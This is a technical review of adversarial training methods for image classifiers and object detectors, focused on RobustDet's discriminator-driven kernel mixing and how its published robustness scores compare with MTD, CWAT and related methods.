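Chen, Xie and colleagues also tried three sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for each of two attacks. On EfficientDet-D3, a mid-sized one-stage detector, this gave 46.7 mAP on clean COCO images, compared with 47.6 for Det-AdvProp and 46.8 for ordinary training. They suspect that having two sets for adversarial images let those images dominate training.

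The headline gains were 1.1 mAP on COCO and 3.8 mAP on COCO-C, a version of COCO with 15 natural distortions such as noise, snow and JPEG compression. Both gains are for EfficientDet-D4, and both combine Det-AdvProp with AutoAugment, a set of image transformations found by automated search. All scores are averages over the ten overlap thresholds:

| Training of EfficientDet-D4 | COCO mAP | COCO-C mAP |
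|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3 | 30.1 |
| AutoAugment alone | 49.5 | 31.5 |
| Det-AdvProp alone | 49.8 | 32.8 |
| Both | 50.4 | 33.9 |

On its own, Det-AdvProp raised mAP across the six detectors tested by 0.3 to 0.8 on COCO and 0.8 to 2.7 on COCO-C. It takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training, but the extra compute does not explain the gains. Training D3 the ordinary way for three times as long added only 0.2 mAP on COCO and nothing on COCO-C.

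Chen, Xie and colleagues report no mAP under attack. The "robust" in their title refers to natural distortions and to images from another dataset, VOC. They compare Det-AdvProp with MTD, both trained at ε = 1, and Det-AdvProp scores higher on D3, with 47.6 against 45.3 on clean images and 30.8 against 29.9 on distorted ones. The comparison does not test resistance to attacks, which is what MTD was designed for. Since Det-AdvProp keeps only the normalisation layers trained on clean images, and was trained with ε of at most 3, it would probably lose nearly all its accuracy at ε = 8.

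### The missing label at test time

During training, the program makes the adversarial images itself, so it can send each image through the right layers. At test time, as Xie and Yuille acknowledge, nobody knows whether an image is clean or adversarial. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the lack of an oracle to choose the path.

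Users therefore cannot combine the best scores of the two paths. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a user who always knew which images were adversarial would get 94.91 on clean images and 46.19 on adversarial ones. A real user has to pick one path for every image, and gets either 94.91 on clean images and 0.10 on adversarial ones, or 82.77 and 46.19. The second choice loses 12 points on clean images, which separate layers were meant to prevent. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, still offers the technique, as switchable batch normalisation, to users who want adversarial training without losing clean accuracy.

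One response is to run both paths and blend their outputs, which lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. Wang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet at ε = 8 with ResNet-26, a smaller classifier, and tested it with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. With all the weight on the clean path, the classifier scored 69.71 on clean images and 0 under attack. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial path, it scored 57.08 and 6.27.

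Another response is to predict which kind of image the network has received. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, built a classifier with four sets of normalisation statistics, one for clean images and one for each of three kinds of perturbation, including ℓ∞. At each normalisation layer, a small network estimates the probability of each kind, and the layer averages the four normalised outputs using those probabilities as weights. RobustDet's discriminator has a similar role, but it sets a detector's convolution weights.

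However, an attacker can also target the small network that predicts whether an image is clean or adversarial. If a perturbation makes this network mistake an adversarial image for a clean one, the image goes mostly through the normalisation layers for clean images, which are the least robust to attack. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack that targets the small network as well as the detector.

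### Adapters

Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights that needs to be separate. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector called the classification token. They trained one token for clean images and another for adversarial images, and shared all other weights. Such small sets of task-specific weights are called adapters. The second token adds only 768 weights to a network of 86 million.

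On ImageNet at ε = 4, the results under 40-step PGD were:

| Training | Token used in the test | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Single | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial images only | Single | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both | Single | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both | Clean | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both | Adversarial | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Changing 768 numbers turns a classifier with no robustness into one that withstands about half of the attacks. But the adversarial token is 6.3 points less robust than plain adversarial training and only 0.8 points more accurate on clean images. Plain adversarial training looks like the better choice for a user who needs robustness and has no label.

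Adapters make it possible to blend the two modes with little computation. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two tokens to get a single network, which they call a model soup and which needs only one pass per image. In a version trained with slightly more weight on adversarial images, an equal mixture scored 81.49 on clean images, between the 78.25 of the adversarial token and the 83.76 of the clean one. Robustness also changes gradually with the mixture. The shared weights are essential because an equal average of two separately trained networks scored 0.14 on clean images. Blending the outputs of the two modes gave a somewhat better compromise than averaging the tokens, but required twice the computation.

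### Removing normalisation

Wang and colleagues avoided the choice of path by removing batch normalisation altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses a version of ResNet that standardises the weights of each layer instead of its features, and trains it on clean and adversarial images together. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8 were:

| Training | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
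| Clean images only, with batch normalisation | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both kinds, with batch normalisation | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| Both kinds, without it (NoFrost) | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

NoFrost loses 2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 16.8 for the network with batch normalisation. Clean accuracy also rose when Lébé and colleagues removed batch normalisation from MTD, but they also changed the optimiser.

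The gain in robustness is less certain. NoFrost's lead over the network with batch normalisation shrinks from 8.9 points under PGD to 3.1 under AutoAttack, and Rebuffi and colleagues also note that the method is weaker against stronger attacks. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested NoFrost at ε = 4, it scored 66.05 on clean images, 8 points less than at ε = 8. This is odd, because training on milder attacks should reduce clean accuracy less. The training settings may have differed, or the network may have learned at ε = 8 to make the training attack less effective. In the second case, its clean accuracy would be higher and its PGD score would overstate its robustness.

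### Separate layers in training only

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, used two sets of normalisation layers during training but only the adversarial set at test time. Their method, AR-AT, adds a loss that pulls the features of each adversarial image towards those of its clean original, so that the adversarial path can learn from the clean one. The loss doesn't move the clean features towards the adversarial ones, because that could make the clean features less useful for classification.

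On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, AR-AT scored 87.82 on clean images and 49.02 under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. Standard adversarial training scored 83.77 and 42.42. With the same type of network and the same budget, the adversarial path in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored 82.77 and 46.19. AR-AT beat both on each measure and needs no label.

Not all of this gain comes from the separate layers. Waseda and colleagues began with a simpler version that pulled the features in both directions and had one set of layers, and then made one change at a time:

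| Version | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One set of layers, two-way pull | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| One set of layers, one-way pull | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| Separate layers, two-way pull | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Separate layers, one-way pull | 85.51 | 49.30 |

Separate layers added about 1.5 points on both measures with the two-way pull and 3 to 4 points with the one-way pull. The one-way pull helped only when the layers were separate.

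AR-AT recovers only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained network to its clean normalisation layers, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Reliably identifying clean images at test time would therefore still add about 5 points to accuracy on them.

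## RobustDet: how a discriminator chooses the convolution weights

RobustDet handles the missing label with a small extra network, the discriminator, which processes each image before detection and sets the detector's convolution weights based on the result. Dong and colleagues chose this design after two tests on an adversarially trained SSD, from which they concluded that learning from clean images and learning from adversarial images interfere with each other when both use the same weights.

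### The conflict between clean and adversarial images

This conflict differs from the one behind MTD. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of two losses with respect to the pixels of the same image. Dong and colleagues compared the gradients of the same loss with respect to the detector's weights, using two kinds of image.

Their first test measures how training on one batch of images changes the loss on another. In the supplement to their paper, Dong and colleagues give the procedure:

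1. Take a detector that has already been through MTD and measure its loss on batch B.
2. Train it for five more steps on a different batch, A.
3. Measure the loss on B again and subtract the first value.

They ran this test 3,000 times with randomly chosen batches. When both batches were clean, the loss on B fell for most images, as it should in normal training. When one batch was clean and the other adversarial, the loss on B rose for most images, regardless of which batch was A. Training on adversarial images harmed learning on clean images more than training on clean images harmed learning on adversarial ones.

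The rise in adversarial loss after training on clean images is not very surprising. MTD had already brought the weights close to a minimum of the adversarial loss, so training towards any other goal would probably raise it. The rise in clean loss is better evidence of a conflict. However, the three reported pairings do not include two adversarial batches, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from overfitting to batch A.

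The second test compares gradients directly. Dong and colleagues define gradient entanglement as

$$R = \frac{g_1^{T} g_2}{|g_2|^2}$$

where $g_1$ is the gradient from clean images and $g_2$ the gradient from adversarial ones. R is the length of $g_1$ along the direction of $g_2$, as a multiple of the length of $g_2$. Suppose a layer has two weights and the adversarial gradient is (2, 0). The last column below gives the approximate change in the adversarial loss when the detector takes one training step of size 0.1 on the clean images.

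| Clean gradient | $g_1^{T} g_2$ | R | Change in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

A step that helps with clean images also helps with adversarial ones in the first row, but raises the adversarial loss in the last row.

Dong and colleagues argue that R should be close to zero in a robust detector, because by the end of training the detector should already have learned the features that clean and adversarial images share. The remaining gradients should then concern features specific to one kind of image, and these features should use separate weights. In the adversarially trained SSD, they found that R was high in many layers and negative in some of the first few.

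However, only negative values of R indicate the kind of conflict the first test found. As the table shows, a positive R means that learning one kind of image helps with the other, at least for small steps. A high positive R may mean that the detector has not separated the two kinds of image, but it does not explain why the loss rose. The size of R is also hard to interpret because it depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the clean gradient in the first row were ten times as long, R would be 5 instead of 0.5, although the angle between the gradients would be the same.

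Dong and colleagues also conclude that the conflict is worse for labels than for box positions. The classification loss rose much more when it was attacked than the localisation loss did when it was attacked. The two losses have different scales, so this comparison is weak on its own. But Dong and colleagues also observed that, under attack, the robust detectors' boxes stayed fairly close to the objects, while the labels were affected more.

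The tests give some support for a conflict but do not establish that it causes most of the lost accuracy. The starting weights and other training settings also affect how much accuracy is lost.

### Mixing stored kernels

A convolution layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image or its features. An ordinary layer applies the same kernels to every image. RobustDet stores M versions of each kernel and mixes them anew for each image:

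1. The discriminator D reads the image x and outputs M weights, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_M$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
2. Each layer multiplies its M stored kernels by these weights and adds them up.
3. The detector processes the image once, with the mixed kernels.

In symbols, the kernel that a layer applies to image x is

$$\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(x)\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the i-th stored kernel. Dong and colleagues call this adversarially-aware convolution, or AAconv.

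Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced this mixing in *Dynamic Convolution* to make small image classifiers more accurate without making them much slower. In their version, each layer computes its own mixing weights from the features it receives, and training adjusts those weights only to improve accuracy. In RobustDet, one discriminator supplies the weights, and it is trained partly to give clean and adversarial images different weights.

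Mixing is cheap because convolution is linear. Applying two kernels separately and adding up their weighted outputs gives the same result as adding up the weighted kernels first:

$$\pi_1(\theta_1 * x) + \pi_2(\theta_2 * x) = (\pi_1\theta_1 + \pi_2\theta_2) * x$$

Mixing two kernels before applying them takes one convolution instead of two. *CondConv* (2019), which introduced a similar layer, makes the same point for larger numbers of kernels. In MobileNetV2, a small classifier, Chen, Dai and colleagues found that storing four kernels instead of one increased computation by only about 4%. RobustDet also has to run its discriminator on every image. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, the discriminator is a ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier. The stored kernels also take up memory, though Dong and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

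Suppose a layer stores two kernels with three weights each. The first, (−1, 0, 1), responds to a change in brightness from left to right, and the second, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), smooths the image. Applied to three neighbouring pixels with values 10, 10 and 20, they output 10 and 12.5. The layer's output depends on how the discriminator weights them:

| Discriminator output | Mixed kernel | Layer output |
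|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.75, 0.10, 0.85) | 10.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.375, 0.25, 0.625) | 11.25 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.40, 0.40) | 12 |

The detector therefore blends the stored kernels rather than switching between a clean path and an adversarial path, and a small change in the discriminator's output produces a small change in the blend. The design does not assign a particular kernel to clean images. With four kernels, for example, clean images might use mostly the first two and adversarial images mostly the last two.

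With more than one layer, mixing the kernels gives a different result from mixing the outputs of whole networks. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by a number, and each layer stores one kernel that multiplies by 1 and another that multiplies by 3. The network multiplies its input by 1 if it uses only the first kernels and by 9 if it uses only the second, so the average of the two outputs is 5 times the input. An equal mixture of the kernels multiplies by 2 in each layer, and so by 4 overall. Training therefore has to make the kernels work in the mixtures that the discriminator produces.

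An experiment by Chen, Dai and colleagues shows how much a network can depend on its mixtures. They trained a small MobileNetV2 with four kernels per layer, then changed how it combined them:

| How the network combined its kernels | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights computed for the image | 69.4 |
| Equal weights | 36.0 |
| Weights computed for a different image | 27.3 |
| Only the kernel with the largest weight | 0.1 |

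When it used only the kernel with the highest weight, the network did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. It had been trained with fairly even weights, so its kernels had rarely been used alone. RobustDet's discriminator learns to separate its weights more sharply, so its kernels might work somewhat better alone, but the wrong mixture could still reduce accuracy a lot.

### How mixing reduces the conflict

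The effect of mixing on training can be worked out exactly for a single layer. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss on a clean image with respect to the mixed kernel. Each stored kernel receives a share of that gradient in proportion to its mixing weight, so a training step of size η changes $\theta_i$ by $-\eta\,\pi_i^{clean} G$. The next adversarial image mixes the stored kernels with its own weights, and its mixed kernel has changed by

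$$-\eta \left(\sum_i \pi_i^{clean}\,\pi_i^{adv}\right) G$$

In an ordinary layer, the factor in brackets would be 1, so what the layer learns from clean images applies in full to adversarial ones. If the discriminator gives clean images the weights (0.9, 0.1) and adversarial images (0.1, 0.9), the factor is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A training step on a clean image then changes the kernel for adversarial images by 18% as much as it would in an ordinary layer, and the kernel for other clean images by 82% as much. With weights of (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98), the two figures are 4% and 96%.

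This fits what Dong and colleagues found when they repeated their tests on RobustDet. Training on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average, and the gradients of the two kinds were almost at right angles. But the calculation shows that the architecture should produce much of this result on its own. If the gradients are taken with respect to the stored kernels, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) reduce R to about 22% of its value in an ordinary layer, whatever the kernels have learned. The tests therefore confirm that the discriminator separated the images in the experiment, but they are weaker evidence that the detector learned features that would resist other attacks.

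### Training the discriminator

The separation lasts only as long as the discriminator can tell clean images from adversarial ones. Dong and colleagues recognised that an attack could mislead it, and wrote that the wrong kernels would be "a disaster for the model". They therefore gave the discriminator its own loss, which trains it to keep its outputs for the two kinds of image far apart.

The loss compares images in groups of three, called triplets. Each triplet has an anchor $x^a$, an image $x^p$ of the same kind and an image $x^n$ of the opposite kind. If the anchor is clean, $x^p$ is another clean image and $x^n$ is an adversarial one. The loss is

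$$L_{aid} = \sum_{\text{triplets}} \Big[ JS\big(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^p)\big) - JS\big(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^n)\big) + \gamma \Big]_+$$

Here JS measures the distance between two sets of mixing weights, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The margin γ is 0.6, so a triplet stops contributing to the loss once the image of the opposite kind is at least 0.6 further from the anchor than the image of the same kind.

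JS stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it for two distributions P and Q, take their average M, measure how far each is from M, and average the two results:

$$JS(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M), \qquad KL(P\|M) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose the discriminator outputs (0.9, 0.1) for both clean images in a triplet and (0.1, 0.9) for the adversarial one. The average of the two different outputs is (0.5, 0.5). In natural logarithms, the divergence of the first output from this average is

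$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37$$

By symmetry the second output gives the same value, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also about 0.37, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. The two clean images have a divergence of 0, so the triplet's loss is 0 − 0.37 + 0.6 = 0.23. The discriminator already separates the images quite clearly but still has to move them further apart.

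With two kernels and symmetrical outputs, the loss reaches zero only at weights of about (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98), so the margin of 0.6 pushes each kind of image towards using almost only one kernel. Four kernels allow more mixing. Outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for clean images and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for adversarial ones have the maximum divergence, yet each kind of image uses an equal mixture of two kernels.

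These figures depend on the base of the logarithm, which Dong and colleagues do not specify. PyTorch, the software library they used, defaults to natural logarithms. In base 2, the divergence in the example would be 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, and the loss would be 0.07. Weights of about (0.92, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.92) would then satisfy the margin.

Strong separation may also make the kernels harder to train. When Chen, Dai and colleagues let their mixing weights become very uneven early in training, only a few kernels were trained at a time. The network reached 64.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 65.4% for the same network with ordinary convolutions. Keeping the weights more even raised accuracy to 69.4%. RobustDet may avoid some of this difficulty because it starts from a detector that already works on clean images.

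The triplet loss gives the discriminator a margin on the images it sees in training, but does not guarantee that the margin holds for others. Since the mixing weights vary smoothly with the image, an attacker can also follow their gradient. The full gradient of the detector's loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_i}\,\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x}$$

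The first part is the usual effect of changing the pixels while the kernels stay fixed, and the second comes from changing the pixels so that the discriminator picks a worse mixture. An adaptive attack uses both. Li and colleagues later found that an attack taking several small steps could easily get past the discriminator.

### Feature reconstruction

RobustDet's third component, consistent features with reconstruction (CFR), is optional. Dong and colleagues call the version that includes it RobustDet*. CFR encourages the backbone to produce similar features for a clean image and its adversarial copy. The idea comes from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a set of random variables and is trained to rebuild the image from them.

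Dong and colleagues placed CFR at conv4_3, the backbone layer that supplies the finest of SSD's six feature grids. They also tried an earlier and a later layer, but this one gave the best accuracy under attack. During training, CFR works as follows:

1. The first part of the backbone processes the image, which may be clean or adversarial.
2. Two extra layers predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature.
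3. The program draws a random value for each feature from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Together these values form the vector z.
4. The detector uses z to find the objects, and a separate network, G, uses z to rebuild the image.

The reconstruction loss compares the rebuilt image with the clean original, even when the input was adversarial:

$$L_{re} = \|G(z) - x_{clean}\|^2$$

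This loss rises when an attack changes the features so much that G rebuilds a different picture. The backbone can lower it by keeping the information that the two versions share and discarding the perturbation. AR-AT, the classifier method with separate normalisation layers, pulls adversarial features directly towards clean ones. CFR does so indirectly, by using the same picture as the reconstruction target for both.

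A second loss keeps the predicted distributions close to a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$L_{kld} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\log \sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

N is the number of features. A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the sum. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is about 3.6. It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the detector cannot remove the randomness by making σ tiny.

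This loss prevents σ from collapsing to zero but not μ, although Dong and colleagues write that it does so for both. The term $\mu_i^2$ is smallest when the mean is zero, so it pulls the means towards zero. The reconstruction and detection losses keep the means useful, because if every mean were zero, the features would carry almost no information about the image and both tasks would fail.

At test time, the detector uses μ directly instead of drawing random values, so it always gives the same output for the same image. It also does not need G. Reconstruction serves only to train the features, and the detector relies on those features rather than a repaired image, although *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes CFR as turning the adversarial image into a clean one.

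CFR improved robustness on VOC, but on COCO it lowered robust mAP slightly under three of the four attacks and by 8 points under the fourth, DAG. Dong and colleagues suspect that VGG16 has too little capacity to learn reconstruction for so many classes.

### The total loss and the training procedure

The total loss combines detection, the discriminator's triplet loss and the two reconstruction terms:

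$$L = \beta\,(L_{det} + a\,L_{aid}) + b\,L_{re} + c\,L_{kld}$$

Dong and colleagues set β = 0.75, a = 3, b = 0.16 and c = 5. Multiplied out, this gives

$$L = 0.75\,L_{det} + 2.25\,L_{aid} + 0.16\,L_{re} + 5\,L_{kld}$$

These coefficients do not show how much each term matters, because the losses have different scales. For example, the triplet loss is summed over all the triplets in a batch, while $L_{kld}$ is averaged over features. Without CFR, RobustDet's loss has only the first two terms.

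Training starts with an SSD that can already detect objects in clean images. In IrisRainbowNeko's official code release, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector (RobustDet)*, the VOC training command loads an SSD whose file name includes a clean mAP of 77.43, and the COCO command loads one trained on clean COCO images. The trainer then makes adversarial images with 20-step PGD at ε = 8 and updates the weights using SGD with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001.

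Both commands select MTD's method for making adversarial images, which attacks each image twice. Two 20-step attacks would require 43 backward passes per update, using the counting method that the CWAT group applied to MTD.

Dong and colleagues report that RobustDet took 18 hours to train, while MTD took 44 hours to reach a similar loss. They present this as a benefit of their method, but the starting weights may account for some of the difference. The released command for training RobustDet specifies a detector trained on clean images, while the command for MTD does not.

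RobustDet also trains on clean images throughout, unlike the original MTD, so their published scores are even harder to compare. A fairer test of dynamic convolution would train an ordinary SSD from the same starting weights on the same mix of clean and adversarial images.

### Why RobustDet is still adversarial training

Researchers classify RobustDet inconsistently. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* calls it both "an alternative to adversarial training" and an "adversarial training method". Lébé and colleagues list it among approaches that rely on adversarial examples during training. Li and colleagues describe it as combining adversarial and standard training for different parts of the network.

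The first description is misleading. RobustDet is adversarial training with a changed architecture, and Dong and colleagues themselves use the term for their procedure. Leaving aside the extra losses and the balance between clean and adversarial images, its training goal is roughly

$$\min_{D,\;\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_M} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{det}\big(f(x;\theta(x)),y\big) + \max_{\delta \in S} L_{det}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta(x+\delta)),y\big)\right]$$

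The maximum over perturbations δ is the same as in Mądry and colleagues' formula, but the detector's weights now depend on the image, and clean images have their own term.

RobustDet relies on adversarial images even more than MTD does, because it also needs them to train its discriminator, whose triplet loss compares them with clean images. The discriminator therefore learns what an attacked image looks like from the particular attack used in training. If another attack changes the pixels differently, the discriminator may choose the wrong kernels, even if the detector has kernels that could have handled the image.

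## RobustDet's published results and what its mAP gap shows

Dong and colleagues published RobustDet's scores in 2022. A stronger test later overturned them, and the score under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7. Papers still quote the 2022 figures, often as the gap between clean and robust mAP, which is easy to misread.

All the scores below are for SSD at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and ε = 8:

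| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Undefended SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| VOC | MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| VOC | CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 50.3 |
| VOC | RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| VOC | RobustDet* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| COCO | Undefended SSD | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
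| COCO | MTD | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 | – |
| COCO | CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 | – |
| COCO | RobustDet | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| COCO | RobustDet* | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

By these figures, RobustDet beat both older methods on every measure. On VOC it scored 24.1 points higher than CWAT on clean images and 12.4 higher than MTD under the classification attack. On COCO it led CWAT by 13.0 points on clean images but only 3.9 under the localisation attack, so most of the improvement there was in clean accuracy.

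### Where the comparison figures come from

The rows come from different tests. Most of MTD's VOC row is from Zhang and Wang, but its score of 18.2 under CWA is for the weaker version that Chen and colleagues trained. CWAT's scores are from 10-step attacks, and RobustDet's are from 20-step attacks.

CWAT appears to lose only 1.0 point under DAG, probably in large part because the attack was weak. The version of DAG that Chen and colleagues used left even their undefended SSD at 29.1, compared with 4.9 in the test by Dong and colleagues.

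On COCO, the MTD and CWAT scores both come from Chen and colleagues, whose undefended SSD scored 45.1 on clean images. MTD lost 20.9 points of clean accuracy against that baseline, compared with 17.8 against the baseline in the table. Using the table's baseline therefore understates MTD's loss on COCO, but overstates it on VOC.

The supplement to the RobustDet paper has a more even comparison, in which Dong and colleagues applied both defences to Faster R-CNN and to YOLOX, a more recent one-stage detector. Zhang and Wang had not tested MTD on either detector, so its scores must be new measurements. The dataset is presumably VOC.

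| Detector | Defence | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 69.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 53.7 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | RobustDet | 67.9 | 26.5 | 38.0 |
| YOLOX | None | 83.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | MTD | 64.2 | 18.1 | 25.2 |
| YOLOX | RobustDet | 79.5 | 32.3 | 39.7 |

RobustDet keeps its lead on Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, but it loses more accuracy under attack on these detectors than on SSD. Under the classification attack, it loses 41.4 points of mAP on Faster R-CNN and 47.2 on YOLOX. YOLOX with RobustDet is 4.1 points more accurate than SSD with RobustDet on clean images, but 9.2 points less accurate under this attack.

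### The size of the gap

Subtracting each robust score in the first table from the same detector's clean score gives sixteen gaps for the SSD versions:

| Dataset | Detector | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | RobustDet | 33.9 | 30.2 | 33.0 | 23.4 |
| VOC | RobustDet* | 28.9 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| COCO | RobustDet | 16.1 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
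| COCO | RobustDet* | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 19.5 |

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* summarises RobustDet's results as "at best a 20 mAP score difference" between clean and adversarial images. This is only roughly right, since the smallest gap is 18.2 points on VOC and 12.2 on COCO, where every gap is below 20. If a reader takes the phrase to mean a gap of at most 20, it is badly wrong for VOC, where seven of the eight gaps exceed 20.

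The smallest gap is the least useful because an attacker can choose the attack. If these four attacks were the only ones available, the relevant gap would be the largest one, which on VOC is 33.9 points for RobustDet and 28.9 for RobustDet*. On COCO it is 17.3 and 19.5 points, respectively. By this measure, RobustDet* looks better on VOC and worse on COCO, where DAG reduces it to 16.5 mAP.

Under the classification attack, RobustDet retains 56% of its clean accuracy on COCO and 55% on VOC. Its mAP gaps are smaller on COCO because its clean score there is lower, at 36.7, not because it is more robust.

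### Why the gap alone misleads

On VOC, RobustDet's published mAP is 27.4 points higher than MTD's on clean images and 12.4 points higher under the classification attack. Comparing only the gap between clean and adversarial mAP would favour MTD, whose gap is 18.9 points against RobustDet's 33.9, but MTD's gap is small mainly because its clean score is low.

It helps to measure the loss from a fixed point, the clean score of the undefended detector. The distance from there to the robust score splits exactly into two parts:

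$$\text{undefended clean} - \text{robust} = \text{clean cost} + \text{gap}$$

For VOC and the classification attack, with the undefended score of 77.5 as the fixed point, this gives:

| Detector | Clean cost | Gap | Total shortfall | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended SSD | 0 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 2% |
| MTD | 29.5 | 18.9 | 48.4 | 61% |
| CWAT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 55.1 | 44% |
| RobustDet | 2.1 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 55% |
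| RobustDet* | 2.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 61% |

MTD loses most of its accuracy before any attack, while RobustDet loses nearly all of its accuracy during the attack. The gap between mAP on clean and attacked images is 28.9 points for both CWAT and RobustDet*, but RobustDet* scores 23.5 points higher than CWAT on both kinds of image.

The retained fraction has the same problem. It puts MTD (61%) ahead of RobustDet (55%) because dividing by MTD's low clean score raises its fraction. A comparison of defences therefore needs both the clean score and the robust score.

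How much a defence's loss of clean accuracy matters depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of the images is adversarial, a detector's average score is very roughly its clean score minus p times its mAP gap (mAP is not an average over images). On the 2022 figures, the undefended SSD scores 77.5 − 75.7p and RobustDet 75.4 − 33.9p, so RobustDet scores higher if more than about 5% of images are under attack. By the same calculation, MTD scores higher than the undefended SSD only if more than about 52% are.

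### Two sources of the gap

RobustDet can lose accuracy on an adversarial image in two ways. The discriminator may give the image the wrong mixture of kernels. Even with the right mixture, the detector may perform worse than on a clean image because the perturbation has made the objects harder to recognise. A better discriminator would fix only the first problem.

A simple model shows how little the published score reveals about the balance between the two. Suppose the discriminator misjudges a share q of the adversarial images. Then

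$$R \approx (1-q)\,R_{right} + q\,R_{wrong}$$

where R is the robust mAP, $R_{right}$ the score with the right weights and $R_{wrong}$ the score with the wrong ones. If the wrong weights are as vulnerable as an undefended SSD, $R_{wrong}$ is about 1.8. RobustDet's score of 41.5 then fits all of these cases:

| Images given the wrong weights | Score with the right weights | Points lost to limited weights | Points lost to wrong weights |
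|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.5 | 33.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 51.4 | 24.0 | 9.9 |
| 46% | 75.4 | 0 | 33.9 |

In the first row, the discriminator never fails and the adversarial weights are mediocre. In the last row, the adversarial weights are as good as the clean ones, but almost half the images are not processed with them. The real discriminator blends kernels instead of switching between two sets, so the division between discriminator errors and weak adversarial weights would be less clear-cut.

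An experiment could separate the two sources by fixing the mixing weights at the values the discriminator normally gives to adversarial images while attacking the detector. The result would estimate $R_{right}$, and the drop from there to the score under a full attack would be the loss caused by wrong weights. Dong and colleagues report neither this test nor how often the discriminator was right under attack.

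In the published results, which count only boxes with a confidence above 0.3, RobustDet's confidence was typically about 0.95 on clean images and 0.65 under the classification attack. The figures for MTD, an ordinary adversarially trained detector, were about 0.7 and 0.6, so RobustDet was only slightly more confident than MTD on adversarial images. This could be because RobustDet's adversarial weights have much the same limits as MTD's, but confidence would also fall if the discriminator mixed in some of the wrong kernels.

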